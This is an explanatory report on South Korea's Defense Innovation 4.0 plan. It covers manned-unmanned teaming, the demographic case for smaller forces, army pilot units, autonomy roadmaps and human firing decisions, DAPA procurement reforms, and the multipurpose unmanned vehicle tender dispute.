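# Defense Innovation 4.0 and manned-unmanned teaming in South Korean defence procurement

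## The plan and the institutions that carry it out

Defense Innovation 4.0 is a plan for reforming the South Korean armed forces around artificial intelligence and other new technology. The Ministry of National Defense drew it up under President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in May 2022. One of its main aims is manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), in which crewed and uncrewed units or vehicles work together on one mission under human command. Korean officials also call this a "manned-unmanned complex combat system".

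Much of the reason is demographic. In *국방혁신 4.0*, a 2022 essay on the idea behind the plan, the Ministry of National Defense's reform office counted 290,000 men aged 20 in 2021 and expected 135,000 in 2040. If the terms of conscription stayed the same, the standing force would then be 350,000 to 365,000, down from 500,000 in 2022. Lee Jae Myung's government kept the goal after Yoon's presidency in its own reform for 2040, according to 송 (2026) in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, a report for the news site iNews24.

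### Who sets policy, who buys and who pays

The ministry sets defence policy, including Defense Innovation 4.0, but the policy does not by itself authorise anyone to order equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top military headquarters, must first decide a requirement, an official statement that the forces need a given system, with its performance, quantity and date. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) then runs the development or purchase. The Agency for Defense Development, a state institute in Daejeon that belongs to DAPA, does most of the research. The National Assembly approves the funding every year.

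The defence ministry had gathered its arms buying into one office in 1999, but corruption cases continued, so President Roh Moo-hyun's government opened DAPA on 1 January 2006 to plan, budget and run weapons programmes. The ministry still strongly influences procurement, since the defence minister chairs the committee that decides how DAPA will pursue a major project and which model it will choose.

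The Assembly reviews the budget project by project. The cuts for 2023 included 30 billion won from command post vehicles, 20.8 billion from a surveillance system for critical facilities and 6.1 billion from development of the KF-21 Boramae fighter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's 3-Axis System Budget Totaling 5.2954 Trillion Won*. The ministry attributed most of the cuts to the progress of the projects. The government and the Assembly also added money for six projects, including work on the "three-axis system", South Korea's combination of pre-emptive strike, missile defence and retaliation against the North.

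In December 2022 Yoon's cabinet also approved a decree to create a presidential defence innovation committee, with the president as chair. The Korea Times' *Korea to create presidential defense innovation committee* (2022) lists its tasks as drawing up innovation plans, coordinating government agencies and private companies, and securing budgets. The committee gave the plan the backing of someone with authority over every ministry, but it also tied the work closely to one president.

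The defence budget itself has two parts. The force improvement budget is the money for developing and buying weapons. The rest, which the ministry calls force maintenance, goes on personnel and running costs. For 2026 the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years* has these figures:

| 2026 defence budget | Billion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Force improvement | 19,965.3 | 30.3% |
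| Force maintenance | 45,898.9 | 69.7% |
| *of which personnel* | *23,686.5* | *35.9%* |
| Total | 65,864.2 | 100% |

About 20.0 trillion won of the 65.9 trillion won defence budget for 2026 is for weapons, which is less than personnel costs. The budget has grown by about a fifth since 2022, when it was 54.6 trillion won, and the steepest annual rise was 7.5% in 2026. As a share of GDP, it has hardly changed over the same period, rising from 2.35% to 2.37%.

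The force improvement budget covers the unmanned vehicles that DAPA buys, while the force maintenance budget covers the pay and training of the soldiers who operate them. Force maintenance also includes 833.3 billion won for "defense informatization", so at least some spending on military computing is outside the weapons budget.

### What counts as a manned-unmanned team

Mine clearance is a good case because the danger to the crew is plain. The Ministry of National Defense's *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, a 2022 list of the Yoon government's defence priorities, pairs a crewed Navy minehunter with an autonomous underwater vehicle that looks for the mines.

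The defence company Hanwha Systems showed a larger version at the naval base in Busan in August 2026. *무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나⋯'AI 지휘통제'가 전쟁의 판 바꾼다* (최, 2026) reports that planning software built on a large language model first produced a search plan. An unmanned boat and an underwater vehicle searched the area, and a detection system analysed their findings and marked the points to clear. Another unmanned boat and a crewed minehunter then went to those points and cleared them. This was a company demonstration with an assumed threat, so it is better evidence of how the work divides between people and machines than of how well the system would perform in a war.

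A remotely piloted drone flying alone is not manned-unmanned teaming. 송 (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, pointed out that the American MQ-9 Reaper has nobody on board, but a pilot and a sensor operator control it from a ground station, supported by maintenance staff and a satellite link. Its crew can carry out a whole mission without any crewed vehicle or unit taking part. The Reaper would be part of a manned-unmanned team if, for example, a tank commander directed it to look behind the next ridge while the tanks advanced.

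Teams of any size also need more automation than a Reaper does, because a fighter pilot cannot steer several aircraft by hand while flying another. Korean industry therefore treats an AI "virtual pilot" as a key technology, according to 최 (2026) in *땅·하늘·바다에도…사람 대신 무인체계가 등장하는 시대*. The human pilot assigns the tasks, and the unmanned aircraft do much of the flying automatically.

Manned-unmanned teams differ from fully autonomous weapons in how much the machines may decide for themselves. A human commander in the team keeps the authority to choose and attack targets, which a fully autonomous weapon would do with no person deciding. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but as 송 noted, this does not require a person to approve each attack. The South Korean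 ministry's roadmap for these systems starts with remote control and ends with a stage it calls autonomous.

### Five areas and sixteen tasks

The fullest official account of the plan is in the Ministry of National Defense's *2022 국방백서* (2023), the defence white paper that came out in February 2023. The ministry divided the reform into five areas and 16 tasks:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles | Readiness of the three-axis system; greater three-axis capability; a Strategic Command |
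| Strategy and operational concepts | A new military strategy; operational concepts based on new technology |
| AI-based core forces | Manned-unmanned teaming; operations in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum; a joint command-and-control network for all domains |
| Force structure and training | A force structure based on new technology; simulation and instrumented training; stronger reserves; science and technology specialists |
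| Research and acquisition | An open research system; a new acquisition process; foundations for defence AI; reorganisation for innovation |

Only one of these areas has a task devoted to teaming, but others also include it. The ministry wanted future joint operations to build on manned-unmanned systems. Under force structure, it promised a "unit structure centered on AI-based manned-unmanned complex and robot systems" on its English pages about *Defense Innovation 4.0*. The acquisition tasks include a fast track so that purchases keep pace with the technology. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, read the plan similarly and stressed the acquisition of manned-unmanned systems and the joint command-and-control network.

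The ministry changed the five areas while it was working on them. The reform office's 2022 essay put research and acquisition first, gave the technological base its own area, and placed the North Korean missile threat under advanced forces. In the white paper, the missile threat takes up the whole first area, and the AI foundations are reduced to one task in the last. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but this order is consistent with the ministry's description of the response to nuclear and missile threats as the top priority in the 2023 budget. Unmanned systems have to compete with that response for the same force improvement money.

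The "4.0" has two meanings. It refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", a common Korean label for AI, robotics, big data and related technologies. It also marks the plan as the fourth attempt at a dramatic change in national defence. The Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Innovation 4.0* gives the sequence:

- In 1988 a long-term study of defence posture led to a joint military command system.
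- A five-year development plan for modernising the forces followed in 1998.
- The Defense Reform of 2006 received a legal basis in the National Defense Reform Act.
- Defense Innovation began in 2022.

The numbering can be confusing because President Moon Jae-in's government (2017 to 2022) called its programme Defense Reform 2.0, which the ministry counts as part of the 2006 reform.

The plan's timetable has three horizons, set at 2027, 2032 and 2040 in the ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* page on implementation. The ministry promised to write detailed plans for tasks due within ten years and to test those plans with pilot units and combat experiments. For later tasks, it offered concepts and a policy direction, which it would revise as technology advanced. Outsiders can therefore hold the ministry to its promises up to 2032 far more easily than to its description of the forces in 2040.

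### From Army TIGER to the Defense AI Center

In the white paper, Yoon's ministry criticised the reform it had inherited, repeating the charge that Moon's government had cut troops and units before the new weapons were there to replace them. The Army shrank from 483,000 soldiers in 2017 to 365,000 in 2022, but its units would not finish reorganising and rearming until the late 2020s. The ministry did continue much of Moon's policy on unmanned systems.

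The Army was already developing Army TIGER, its programme for units that combine soldiers, armoured vehicles, drones and ground robots on one network. *Combat Systems Integrated with Advanced Technologies*, Yang's December 2021 article for The Asia Business Daily, explained the idea. AI analyses video from reconnaissance drones, attack drones strike based on that analysis, and soldiers in wheeled armoured vehicles move in to finish the fight. The Army had begun combat experiments in 2020. It planned to finish them by 2023, put two battalion-sized units through trial operations in 2024 and 2025, and then extend the system to brigades and divisions.

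The defence ministry's planning dates from the same period. At a meeting on 28 July 2021, Moon's defence minister, Seo Wook, and the senior commanders agreed to acquire AI-based unmanned combat systems early. Yang reported in *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems... Gradual Organizational Restructuring* that the ministry moved responsibility for the rapid fielding of drones and robots to its Defense Reform Office and planned a science and technology committee under the minister. The Joint Chiefs were to work the new systems into their concept for joint operations. In February 2022, weeks before the election that Yoon won, the defence and science ministries issued a joint strategy for using data, networks and AI in defence, which Yang described in *Apply National Strategic Technology to the Defense Sector*.

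When the ministry reported to Yoon on 22 July 2022, it was partly presenting existing work on a larger scale. According to Yang's *Establishment of Military Forces Equipped with Manned and Unmanned Systems*, the main novelty was that every service would now have a pilot unit like the Army TIGER brigade. The Navy's 5th Flotilla would try mine clearance, and the Air Force's 20th Fighter Wing would fly fighters together with stealthy drones. The 1st Marine Division would pair amphibious assault vehicles with robots that clear obstacles. The ministry also promised a Defense AI Center by 2024, led by a civilian expert, and about 1,000 AI specialists within five years.

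The reform was launched in 2022, but its basic plan dates from 2023. The ministry's English page lists the reform under 2022, and in its publications that autumn the ministry still described the basic plan as forthcoming. In December 2022 it completed a narrower plan for unmanned systems, with 12 tasks that ranged from radio frequencies and security standards to changes in procurement. By the time of its February 2023 white paper, it had drawn up the basic plan, which has 16 tasks. Kim (2023), in *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰*, a journal article from a state institute for defence technology planning, dates the public announcement to March 2023.

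Yoon's committee first met on 11 May 2023. The president's call there for a Strategic Command drew attention, according to Yang in *Is the 'Strategic Command' Mentioned by Yoon Necessary?*. That year the Ministry of National Defense drafted a decree, *드론작전사령부령안* (2023), for a Drone Operations Command to carry out reconnaissance, strikes and electronic warfare. The draft cites the basic plan as one ground for the new command. A more immediate ground was that North Korean drones had crossed into the South on 26 December 2022.

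The Defense AI Center opened on schedule in April 2024 at the Agency for Defense Development in Daejeon, with about 110 civilian and military staff. According to the Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, the center develops technology for manned-unmanned teaming and battlefield awareness, and adapts civilian AI to military use. The day the center opened, the defence and science ministers signed an agreement to cooperate on AI, semiconductors, space and cyberspace.

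In the white paper, the ministry had given the centre the wider job of pulling together the AI work that the services, DAPA and the research institutes were each doing on their own, and of improving the standards and security rules for military data. As part of a research agency, the centre is well placed to develop the technology, but it has no authority over what the forces buy. Anything it develops still needs a requirement from the Joint Chiefs and a contract from DAPA before it reaches a unit.

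## Manned-unmanned teaming as a goal of force design

Under Defense Innovation 4.0, planners assume that machines will do part of a unit's work, and decide on that basis how many soldiers the unit needs and what those soldiers do. This goes further than giving a robot to an existing squad, which would keep the same soldiers and work much as before. The Ministry of National Defense therefore put the new unit structure in the same task as an estimate of the size of the future standing force.

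Lee Jae Myung's government took the same view. Its defence minister at the time, Ahn Gyu-baek, said in June 2026 that South Korea must "redesign our personnel, units and force structure with the demographic cliff in mind", according to Jeon (2026) in *Defense minister calls for AI-driven military overhaul to meet shifting war paradigm*. In industry, Park Mae-hun, who heads teaming research at Hanwha Aerospace, saw little reason to use unmanned systems if the military operates as before, Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield*.

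Delay is more serious for a force designed this way. A crew waiting for a new tank can keep using its old one, but a unit that planners have already shrunk to make room for a robot must operate without the robot or the soldiers it was meant to replace until the robot arrives.

### From remote control to full autonomy

The Ministry of National Defense planned to build teaming in three stages, but its page on the subject gives no dates. The dates come from a separate ministry roadmap for military AI, which the Asan Institute described in October 2022:

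| Stage | Teaming | Military AI | Date for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly remote control | Early autonomy: AI analyses images in surveillance systems | By 2023 |
| 2 | Pilot use of semi-autonomous systems | Semi-autonomy: unmanned combat vehicles and boats recognise and judge what is around them | By 2027 |
| 3 | Wider semi-autonomy, then full autonomy | Full autonomy: AI also makes decisions | From 2028 |

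The two roadmaps do not match exactly. Image analysis, the AI task for 2023, has little to do with whether someone steers a vehicle remotely. The last stage of teaming also begins with semi-autonomous systems spreading through the forces, so 2028 is at best the year that stage starts, and neither roadmap sets a year for finishing it.

South Korea's newest ground vehicle combines features of the first two stages. At a demonstration in September 2026, Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET followed an employee across a test track with nobody controlling it, and later carried supplies to a preset destination. Bahk reported that it was under remote control for fast driving.

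### A pilot unit in each service

The ministry planned to convert the forces in steps, starting with a pilot unit in each service. Each pilot unit would propose what it needed, try it, correct the faults and confirm that the result worked. The ministry would then extend the new structure to other units.

The Army's pilot unit is a brigade of the 25th Infantry Division in Yangju, north of Seoul. The Army set it up in June 2022 to develop concepts, unit structures and tactics for AI and unmanned systems, according to Grevatt in *RoK Army sets up 'Army Tiger Demonstration Brigade' to lead AI integration*. Trials were to begin in 2024, and the brigade was to become operational in 2025. The Army would then gradually convert all its combat brigades by 2040, but the ministry made this conditional on successful trials.

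Soldiers from the 25th Division used teaming to scout and secure a facility for weapons of mass destruction in a 2025 exercise with American forces. In 2026 the Army began a new series of trials with much smaller units. It launched an experimental "integrated unmanned combat unit" on 28 January, with sections for drones, counter-drone defence, robots, cyber and electromagnetic operations, networks and support. On 29 July it launched a squad that mixes soldiers and machines, according to NewsTomato's *육군, AI·로봇 결합한 2040년 미래군 청사진 공개…유무인복합부대 전환 가속* (2026).

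*Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the Army plans to extend the squad trial to a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028. The new trials may address questions that the brigade left open, so they do not prove that the original schedule has slipped. But if the Army first tries a mixed battalion of this kind in 2028, it will have about 12 years to learn from the trial and convert every combat brigade.

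The Army also plans 14 types of pilot unit under Army TIGER+, the latest version of its programme. It previously waited for finished technology, but now wants to try technology in the field first and use the results to set its requirements.

### The manpower argument

The Ministry of National Defense expects teaming to "resolve the problem of manpower shortage". Its reasoning has three steps:

1. The number of young men will fall too far for South Korea to keep a conscript force of the present size.
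2. Machines can take over much of the guarding, scouting and supply work that soldiers do now.
3. A smaller force with such machines can therefore be as strong as the present one.

The population figures are the firmest part of the argument. According to 송, the number of 20-year-old men fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and the ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043. Men who turn 20 in 2043 were born in about 2023, so their number is already largely known. The number of conscripts will be smaller still, because some men fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers.

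The pool shrinks by about 11% between 2022 and 2035, then by almost half in the following eight years. The ministry has some time before the steeper fall, but the Asan Institute estimated that a weapon takes about ten years to reach units, so programmes meant to fill the gap of the late 2030s have to start in the 2020s.

It is less certain that machines can do the work with fewer people. Guarding is the most promising case. Soldiers now keep a continuous watch at the General Outposts (GOP), the line of guard posts and fences near the border with North Korea. Under the ministry's plan, AI would look for anything unusual and mobile troops would respond. Fixed cameras and sensors need no drivers, and one person can watch many of them, so the plan could plausibly reduce the number of soldiers needed.

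A scouting drone or supply vehicle needs more support. Like the Reaper, it needs operators and mechanics. It also needs people to analyse what it finds, manage its spare parts and step in when the data link fails or the system identifies the wrong target. 송 pointed out that a drone in perfect condition may be of little use if an enemy jams the link or attacks the control station. The US Marine Corps created its first dedicated maintenance unit for large unmanned aircraft in June 2026.

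The armed forces will also have to compete with industry for people with these skills. South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, including 6,561 in software, according to a government survey cited by 송. An infantry soldier replaced by a robot cannot simply become a software engineer or a drone mechanic. The Army is trying to teach all soldiers to fly drones, under a policy it calls "500,000 drone warriors", but this basic skill does not make them specialists.

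The Army used manned and unmanned systems together in an exercise on 14 October 2026 at a training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. Nineteen reconnaissance drones of nine types sent video to a command post. An AI system recommended weapons, a battalion commander gave the order, and a mortar and explosive drones attacked. Unmanned vehicles and drones then checked a minefield before the soldiers entered it. Combat engineers cleared a passage, an unmanned team went through first, and tanks and armoured vehicles followed. Soldiers still had to dismount and fight through the final position, where drones and ground vehicles brought them supplies.

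Army leaders acknowledged that they still had to solve a shortage of operators and make the different systems work together. Major General Lee Kyung-jin, the Army's policy chief, wanted one person to operate several machines instead of just one, Bahk reported. Much of the manpower argument depends on that ratio, because a robot with its own operator moves a soldier out of danger without reducing the number of soldiers needed, and it still requires people for maintenance. The exercise included a group of drones controlled from a single ground station, so some one-to-many control already exists. But the enemy was simulated, and the event, which was also a showcase of 85 kinds of equipment for officials, companies and researchers, did not measure how many soldiers the machines could replace.

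Even if unmanned systems reduce the number of troops needed, a smaller force will be as strong only if the systems arrive in time. Past births determine when conscripts will run short, but delivery of the systems depends on trials, contracts and annual budgets. South Korea's 2006 reform also relied on technology to replace troops. It aimed to cut the forces from about 690,000 to 500,000, with fewer corps and divisions, and to make up the difference with advanced weapons.

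Safety is a separate reason for teaming. The Army wants drones and robots to find threats and enter dangerous areas ahead of its troops. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes this concept as a way to reduce soldiers' exposure to danger. That would be a good reason to buy the machines even if teaming saved no personnel, but it would not be a reason to plan for a smaller force.

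### The June 2026 reform outline

The Lee government made the manpower argument central to its own reform. In June 2026 its defence ministry published an outline that named a troop-saving force, strengthened by AI-based manned-unmanned systems, as the end state for 2040. 송 gives the main figures:

| | Now | 2040 target |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts' share of active troops | 60% | 37% |
| Officers' and non-commissioned officers' share | 40% | 63% |
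| Total defence personnel | About 560,000 | About 500,000 |
| GOP guards | About 22,000 | About 6,000 |

Total defence personnel includes civilian staff and standing reservists. The ministry wants more of both, so active troops will fall by more than the total. The guard figure is especially useful because it links a number of soldiers to a specific job that machines would take over. Ahn made the guard cut conditional on staged reviews of whether the new system works. The ministry also wants about 30 times as many drones by 2040, but outsiders cannot check its progress because it has not published the current or target number.

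The target for officers and non-commissioned officers may be the hardest to meet. The ministry's reform office expected a standing force of about 350,000 for 2040, which would need about 220,000 of them if they made up 63% of the force. The 2022 force of 500,000 needed 200,000, or 40%. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different years, but it suggests that the smaller force would need more career soldiers from a much smaller generation.

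Lee's proposed change to conscription would make the forces depend on unmanned systems sooner. It would cut conscripts' service from 18 months to 10 and increase the number of technically trained non-commissioned officers, according to *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026). An intake of 120,000 men a year would fill 180,000 posts at 18 months but only 100,000 at 10. The presidential office said in August that it would settle the details by the end of 2026 and start the system in 2027 (이, 2026, *대통령 띄운 '선택 모병제'… 靑 "연내 발표, 2027년 시행"*). The number of conscripts could then drop well before the steepest fall in the population.

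The outline is not yet a formal plan. In September 2025 the ministry set up a task force to write a new Basic Plan for Defense Reform under the Defense Reform Act, aiming to finish by June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*. On 5 August 2026 the ministry presented a reform blueprint centred on the 2040 teaming goal, Edaily reported in *이재명 정부 국방개혁 본격화* (2026). But on 3 September it was still drawing up the basic plan, and the staffing figures were not final, 송 reported. Kang Shin-chul, who has since replaced Ahn as minister, promised at his confirmation hearing to pursue reform and prepare for AI warfare. The ministry appears not to have issued the plan by early December 2026.

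There is also no sign that the government has formally ended Defense Innovation 4.0. The new basic plan will presumably replace it as the main guide to reform, but the ministry did not mention a repeal when it announced the task force. The task force's secretary has the title Director of Defense Innovation Planning. The new government has therefore inherited the teaming goal before completing its own plan.

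### Full autonomy and the decision to fire

The roadmap's promise of full autonomy is hard to reconcile with what officials and manufacturers say about weapons. In the third stage, the AI is to gain *gyeolsim* ("decision") intelligence. The Army uses the same word for a commander's decisions. Yet at the October exercise, the AI system only recommended weapons, and the battalion commander made the final choice.

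Hanwha Aerospace also describes firing as a human decision. The AI on its vehicle can detect and track a target, but Park said that when identification depends on video, an AI recommendation is not enough and a person must verify that the target is hostile before it is fired on. The company nevertheless aims to make its unmanned vehicles capable of fully autonomous missions by 2035, according to 최.

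These positions are compatible if "full autonomy" covers everything except the decision to attack. A vehicle could then choose its route, search an area and deliver ammunition without help, but wait for a person's approval before firing. This reading fits what the Army and Hanwha have shown so far. But the ministry's roadmap does not state such a limit, and "full autonomy" could also mean that a commander approves a mission in advance and the machine selects targets within it. Both arrangements could count as human command, though the second would give the commander much less control over each attack.

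The Army's plans to save manpower make the question more pressing. An operator supervising one armed vehicle can study its video before approving a shot, but an operator with ten vehicles in contact with the enemy at once has less time for each decision and more reason to accept the AI's recommendation. If the data link breaks, the operator can no longer approve anything. The vehicle must either hold its fire, which makes jamming an effective defence, or act without approval.

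A planned defence AI law could set limits. Members of the National Assembly received the bill in January 2026, and on 7 October the ministry told them it wanted the law in place by the end of the year, according to the Financial News in *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (2026). The ministry says the law is meant to make AI safe and reliable as the forces develop and use it. The ministry has also created a bureau for AI planning and an assistant minister's post to coordinate the work from purchase to operation. The law is part of a wider effort to build "sovereign AI", meaning AI under South Korea's control, as 오 (2026) reported in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*.

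A law on safety and reliability could require the forces to test how often a system mistakes a civilian for a soldier, and still leave open whether a person must approve each shot. The US rules go somewhat further on design. 송 noted that they require operators to be able to check what an autonomous weapon is doing and switch its functions on or off when necessary. For South Korea's mixed units, a useful rule would also have to cover how many armed machines one person may supervise and what those machines may do after losing contact.

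## How DAPA changed its purchasing, and the test case of the unmanned vehicle

The Army can convert its units only as fast as DAPA supplies the machines. DAPA's normal procedure suits tanks, ships and aircraft, which take years to develop and stay in service for decades. Drones and software change much faster, so the government has added quicker procedures since 2020 and plans several more. The best test so far is the multipurpose unmanned vehicle, a small ground vehicle for carrying supplies, scouting, evacuating wounded soldiers and providing fire support. DAPA placed a trial order in 2020 and signed a production contract in September 2026.

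### The ordinary route

A major weapon normally goes through six steps:

1. Requirement: one of the services asks for a system, and the Joint Chiefs set the requirement.
2. Prior study: DAPA examines whether industry should develop the system or whether an existing product would do, and what each would cost.
3. Verification: the defence ministry checks that the forces need the system and how urgent it is.
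4. Development or purchase: DAPA pays for a prototype or invites bids for an existing product.
5. Testing: the service that will use the system tests it against the requirement.
6. Production: DAPA signs a contract, and the manufacturer delivers to units.

These checks reduce the risk that the government will spend heavily on a weapon the forces do not need or that does not work. But the Joint Chiefs have to set a weapon's performance figures years before any soldier uses it. In Bahk's *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (2026), a ministry official called the system too rigid for technologies that evolve within weeks. The official wanted to field equipment first and keep upgrading it based on troops' feedback.

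That would reverse the usual order, in which a product must meet its full specification before units receive it. The risk is acceptable for a cheap drone that soldiers expect to lose, but it is greater for an armed vehicle that drives among them.

### Faster routes

Some of the quicker routes already exist, while others still need a law or a detailed plan:

| Route | What changes | Status in early December 2026 |
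|---|---|---|
| Rapid demonstration purchase | Troops try a few units of an existing product before the Joint Chiefs set a full requirement | In use since 2020 |
| Integrated requirements planning | Officials carry out the first three steps together | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Act on Defense Advanced Capabilities Projects | A separate, faster system for AI, drones and similar technology | Proposed law |
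| Certification of commercial drones | The forces approve products in advance, so that DAPA can buy them quickly | Proposal |
| Joint drone buying across government | DAPA combines the orders of several ministries | Planned to start in 2027 |

DAPA launched a rapid demonstration purchase programme for products that use new technology. Yang's *Introduction of Vertical Takeoff and Landing Drones This Year* lists a small reconnaissance drone with an operating radius of more than 200 km among the early candidates. A purchase under the programme gives the Army practical experience on which to base a requirement but does not commit DAPA to buying more.

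Pilot projects can also include development. In 2024 DAPA approved a two-year project for an unmanned anti-drone vehicle for the Marines, with a 40 mm weapon and a prototype due in the second half of 2026 (Arthur, 2024, *South Korean military paves way for robotic vehicles in its ranks*). In *The Plans for Rapid Development of Advanced Weapons in Korea*, 박 (2023) discussed a new rapid research and development scheme and argued that Defense Innovation 4.0 required a review of how the country develops weapons.

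Integrated requirements planning, the broadest change now in force, rests on a 30 December 2025 amendment to the Defense Acquisition Program Act. Previously, DAPA began its prior study only after the Joint Chiefs had decided the requirement, so it could discover too late that industry could not meet one of the figures. In a May 2026 notice, the Ministry of National Defense said that merging the steps would shorten the review and remove duplicated work, and would improve the requirement because officials would consider policy, technology and procurement together.

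The reform does not change the later steps. Companies still have to bid, pass tests and negotiate a price, and the Joint Chiefs still set the performance requirements in advance. After five months, it is too early to tell how much time the reform saves.

DAPA proposed going further in its report to President Lee on 5 August 2026. According to Kim (2026), in *"Korea's Defense Industry Is Irreplaceable" Declaration*, it wants an Act on Defense Advanced Capabilities Projects to bring in advanced weapons sooner, and more rapid pilot projects for AI and unmanned systems. The defence ministry has separately called for a law on buying drones and other fast-changing technology, which may be the same bill. The National Assembly appears to have passed neither by early December.

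### The Defense Drone Agency

On 1 November 2026 the Defense Drone Agency replaced the Drone Operations Command that Yoon's government had created. The command had carried out missions with its own units, which are now moving to the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps. The new agency focuses on planning, testing and helping the forces buy drones. It has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the command, but the share who are officers ranked major or above has risen from 17% to more than half (Bahk, 2026, *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*).

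The agency has less power over purchases than its name suggests. Each service still submits its own requirements. The agency looks for overlaps and tries to standardise the equipment, the Joint Chiefs make the final decision, and DAPA signs the contracts. The agency could speed up buying by settling disagreements between the services early, but it could also add another review to each request.

Its most promising task is certification. The ministry wants a system modelled on Blue UAS, the US programme for approving commercial drones for military use. A company would submit a finished drone, the agency would help test it against military standards, and DAPA could then buy it faster. Much of the testing would happen before any unit placed an order, so a new model could replace an old one without a new procurement programme. This matters for the more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones that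 the ministry plans to buy.

Another plan could have the opposite effect. 최 reported that in June 2026 DAPA proposed combining drone orders from across the government and buying large numbers of a few models instead of small numbers of many. Large orders should lower prices and help South Korean manufacturers, but they could also leave the forces with thousands of outdated drones if the technology advances and the contracts don't allow for upgrades.

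Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, a private research group, doubted that the military knows how to buy drones. Shin complained that procurement takes far too long and that the forces keep adding expensive systems to their drones. New legislation could shorten procurement, but a faster procedure would not reduce the cost of the added systems, which depends on what the services ask for.

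### A law built around single weapons

None of these routes directly addresses a criticism made in the same year as the basic plan. In *Strategies for Autonomous MUM-T Defense Industry*, Kim (2023) objected that the acquisition law divides military equipment into weapon systems and support systems. Manned-unmanned teaming fits this division poorly because its value comes from how several machines and people work together. Kim found that South Korea was trying out teaming device by device within each service and doing less than leading NATO countries to develop how the systems operate together.

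Kim proposed a third legal category for the things that let a weapon work in a team, including software, AI, radio frequencies and common standards. The paper also used a NATO scale for how closely other forces can work with a drone. At level 1 they receive its video indirectly, and at level 5 they control the whole flight, including take-off and landing. Kim estimated that South Korean technology was at about level 1 and American technology at level 5. The 2026 exercises suggest that the forces have since made progress.

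The legal category would not matter much if DAPA wrote good requirements for the team as a whole. But if an agency buys a drone, a ground vehicle and a radio under separate contracts, each can pass its own tests and still not work with the others.

### Two trial vehicles

Hyundai Rotem, which makes tanks and trains, won the first order for multipurpose unmanned vehicles through rapid demonstration purchase. Janes reported that the company announced the contract on 24 November 2020 and was to supply two vehicles within six months. The vehicles were a version of the company's six-wheeled HR-Sherpa.

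Hyundai Rotem delivered the vehicles on 7 July 2021, about seven and a half months after the announcement, and said the delivery was on schedule. According to Woo's *Hyundai Rotem Delivers Korea's First Military Unmanned Vehicle*, they met all 25 performance requirements. They could drive by remote control, follow a set route or follow a soldier, and carry more than 200 kg. The military then planned six months of pilot operation to find out what needed improvement.

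The rapid route had delivered a new kind of vehicle to soldiers in well under a year, but the larger purchase took much longer. DAPA opened a competitive tender in April 2024 with a budget of 49.63 billion won (about $37 million). The notice required production to finish by December 2026 but did not give a quantity. Hyundai Rotem pointed out that only its vehicle had operated in South Korea for more than two years, but the trial did not entitle the company to the order.

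Its rival, Hanwha Aerospace, had been developing the Arion-SMET since 2016. The US military tried the second generation in Hawaii in December 2023, and Hanwha entered a third in the South Korean competition. The wait therefore let DAPA choose from better products than in 2020. The Arion-SMET carries about 450 kg. 최 reported that it also warns its operator when the radio signal weakens and drives back along its earlier route if the link fails.

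### The dispute over scoring

The Army tested both vehicles from September 2024 to February 2025 and judged both suitable for combat use. To choose between them, DAPA planned to compare six performance figures, including top speed, range, payload and remote-control distance. These four describe a vehicle on its own, which fits Kim's criticism. A high top speed does not show that a vehicle works well with a squad.

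Each company had submitted figures from its own tests with its proposal. 비즈한국's *Will this become the next KDDX project?* reported that the companies had picked the testing bodies, but Asia Economy's *Hanwha's Arionsmet Successfully Completes Army Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Performance Verification Evaluation Independently* (2026) reported that DAPA had designated those bodies. The dispute was about what to do when a new test of the actual vehicle gave a different result.

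DAPA decided to count the new result only if it was worse than the proposal. The rule could change the winner, as these invented speeds show:

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the proposal | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed in DAPA's test | 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed counted under DAPA's rule | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed counted if the test decides | 60 km/h | 50 km/h |

Hyundai Rotem wanted the test to decide the selection, arguing that it was unfair to treat the companies' own figures as a limit because they had measured them in different conditions. The argument is strong if the purpose is to find the better vehicle. Reports differ even on the Arion-SMET's top speed. 이 (2026), in *1년 표류 끝···한화에어로 軍 무인차 사업자 선정*, gave 43 km/h, 최 gave 50 km/h on paved roads, and Bahk gave 60 km/h. The differences may come from the model or the surface, and a common test would remove such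 doubts.

Hanwha Aerospace wanted the proposal to limit how much performance a bidder could get credit for, which is also a reasonable position. A proposal is a formal offer, and a company that can improve on it later has less reason to make it accurate. A limit also stops a bidder from gaining points by modifying its vehicle after the deadline.

DAPA made the disagreement worse. It had told the companies that it would test maximum performance, but the tender did not explain how the results would affect the score. 비즈한국 reported that after two meetings in March 2025, DAPA asked both companies to accept its method and promise not to complain or sue. Hyundai Rotem objected in April. 뉴스토마토's *(단독)'2년 지연' 다목적 무인차량, 수차례 이의제기 끝 가격투찰 완료* (2026) reports that DAPA at first kept to its rule but later accepted Hyundai Rotem's demand so that the project could continue, and that Hanwha eventually agreed.

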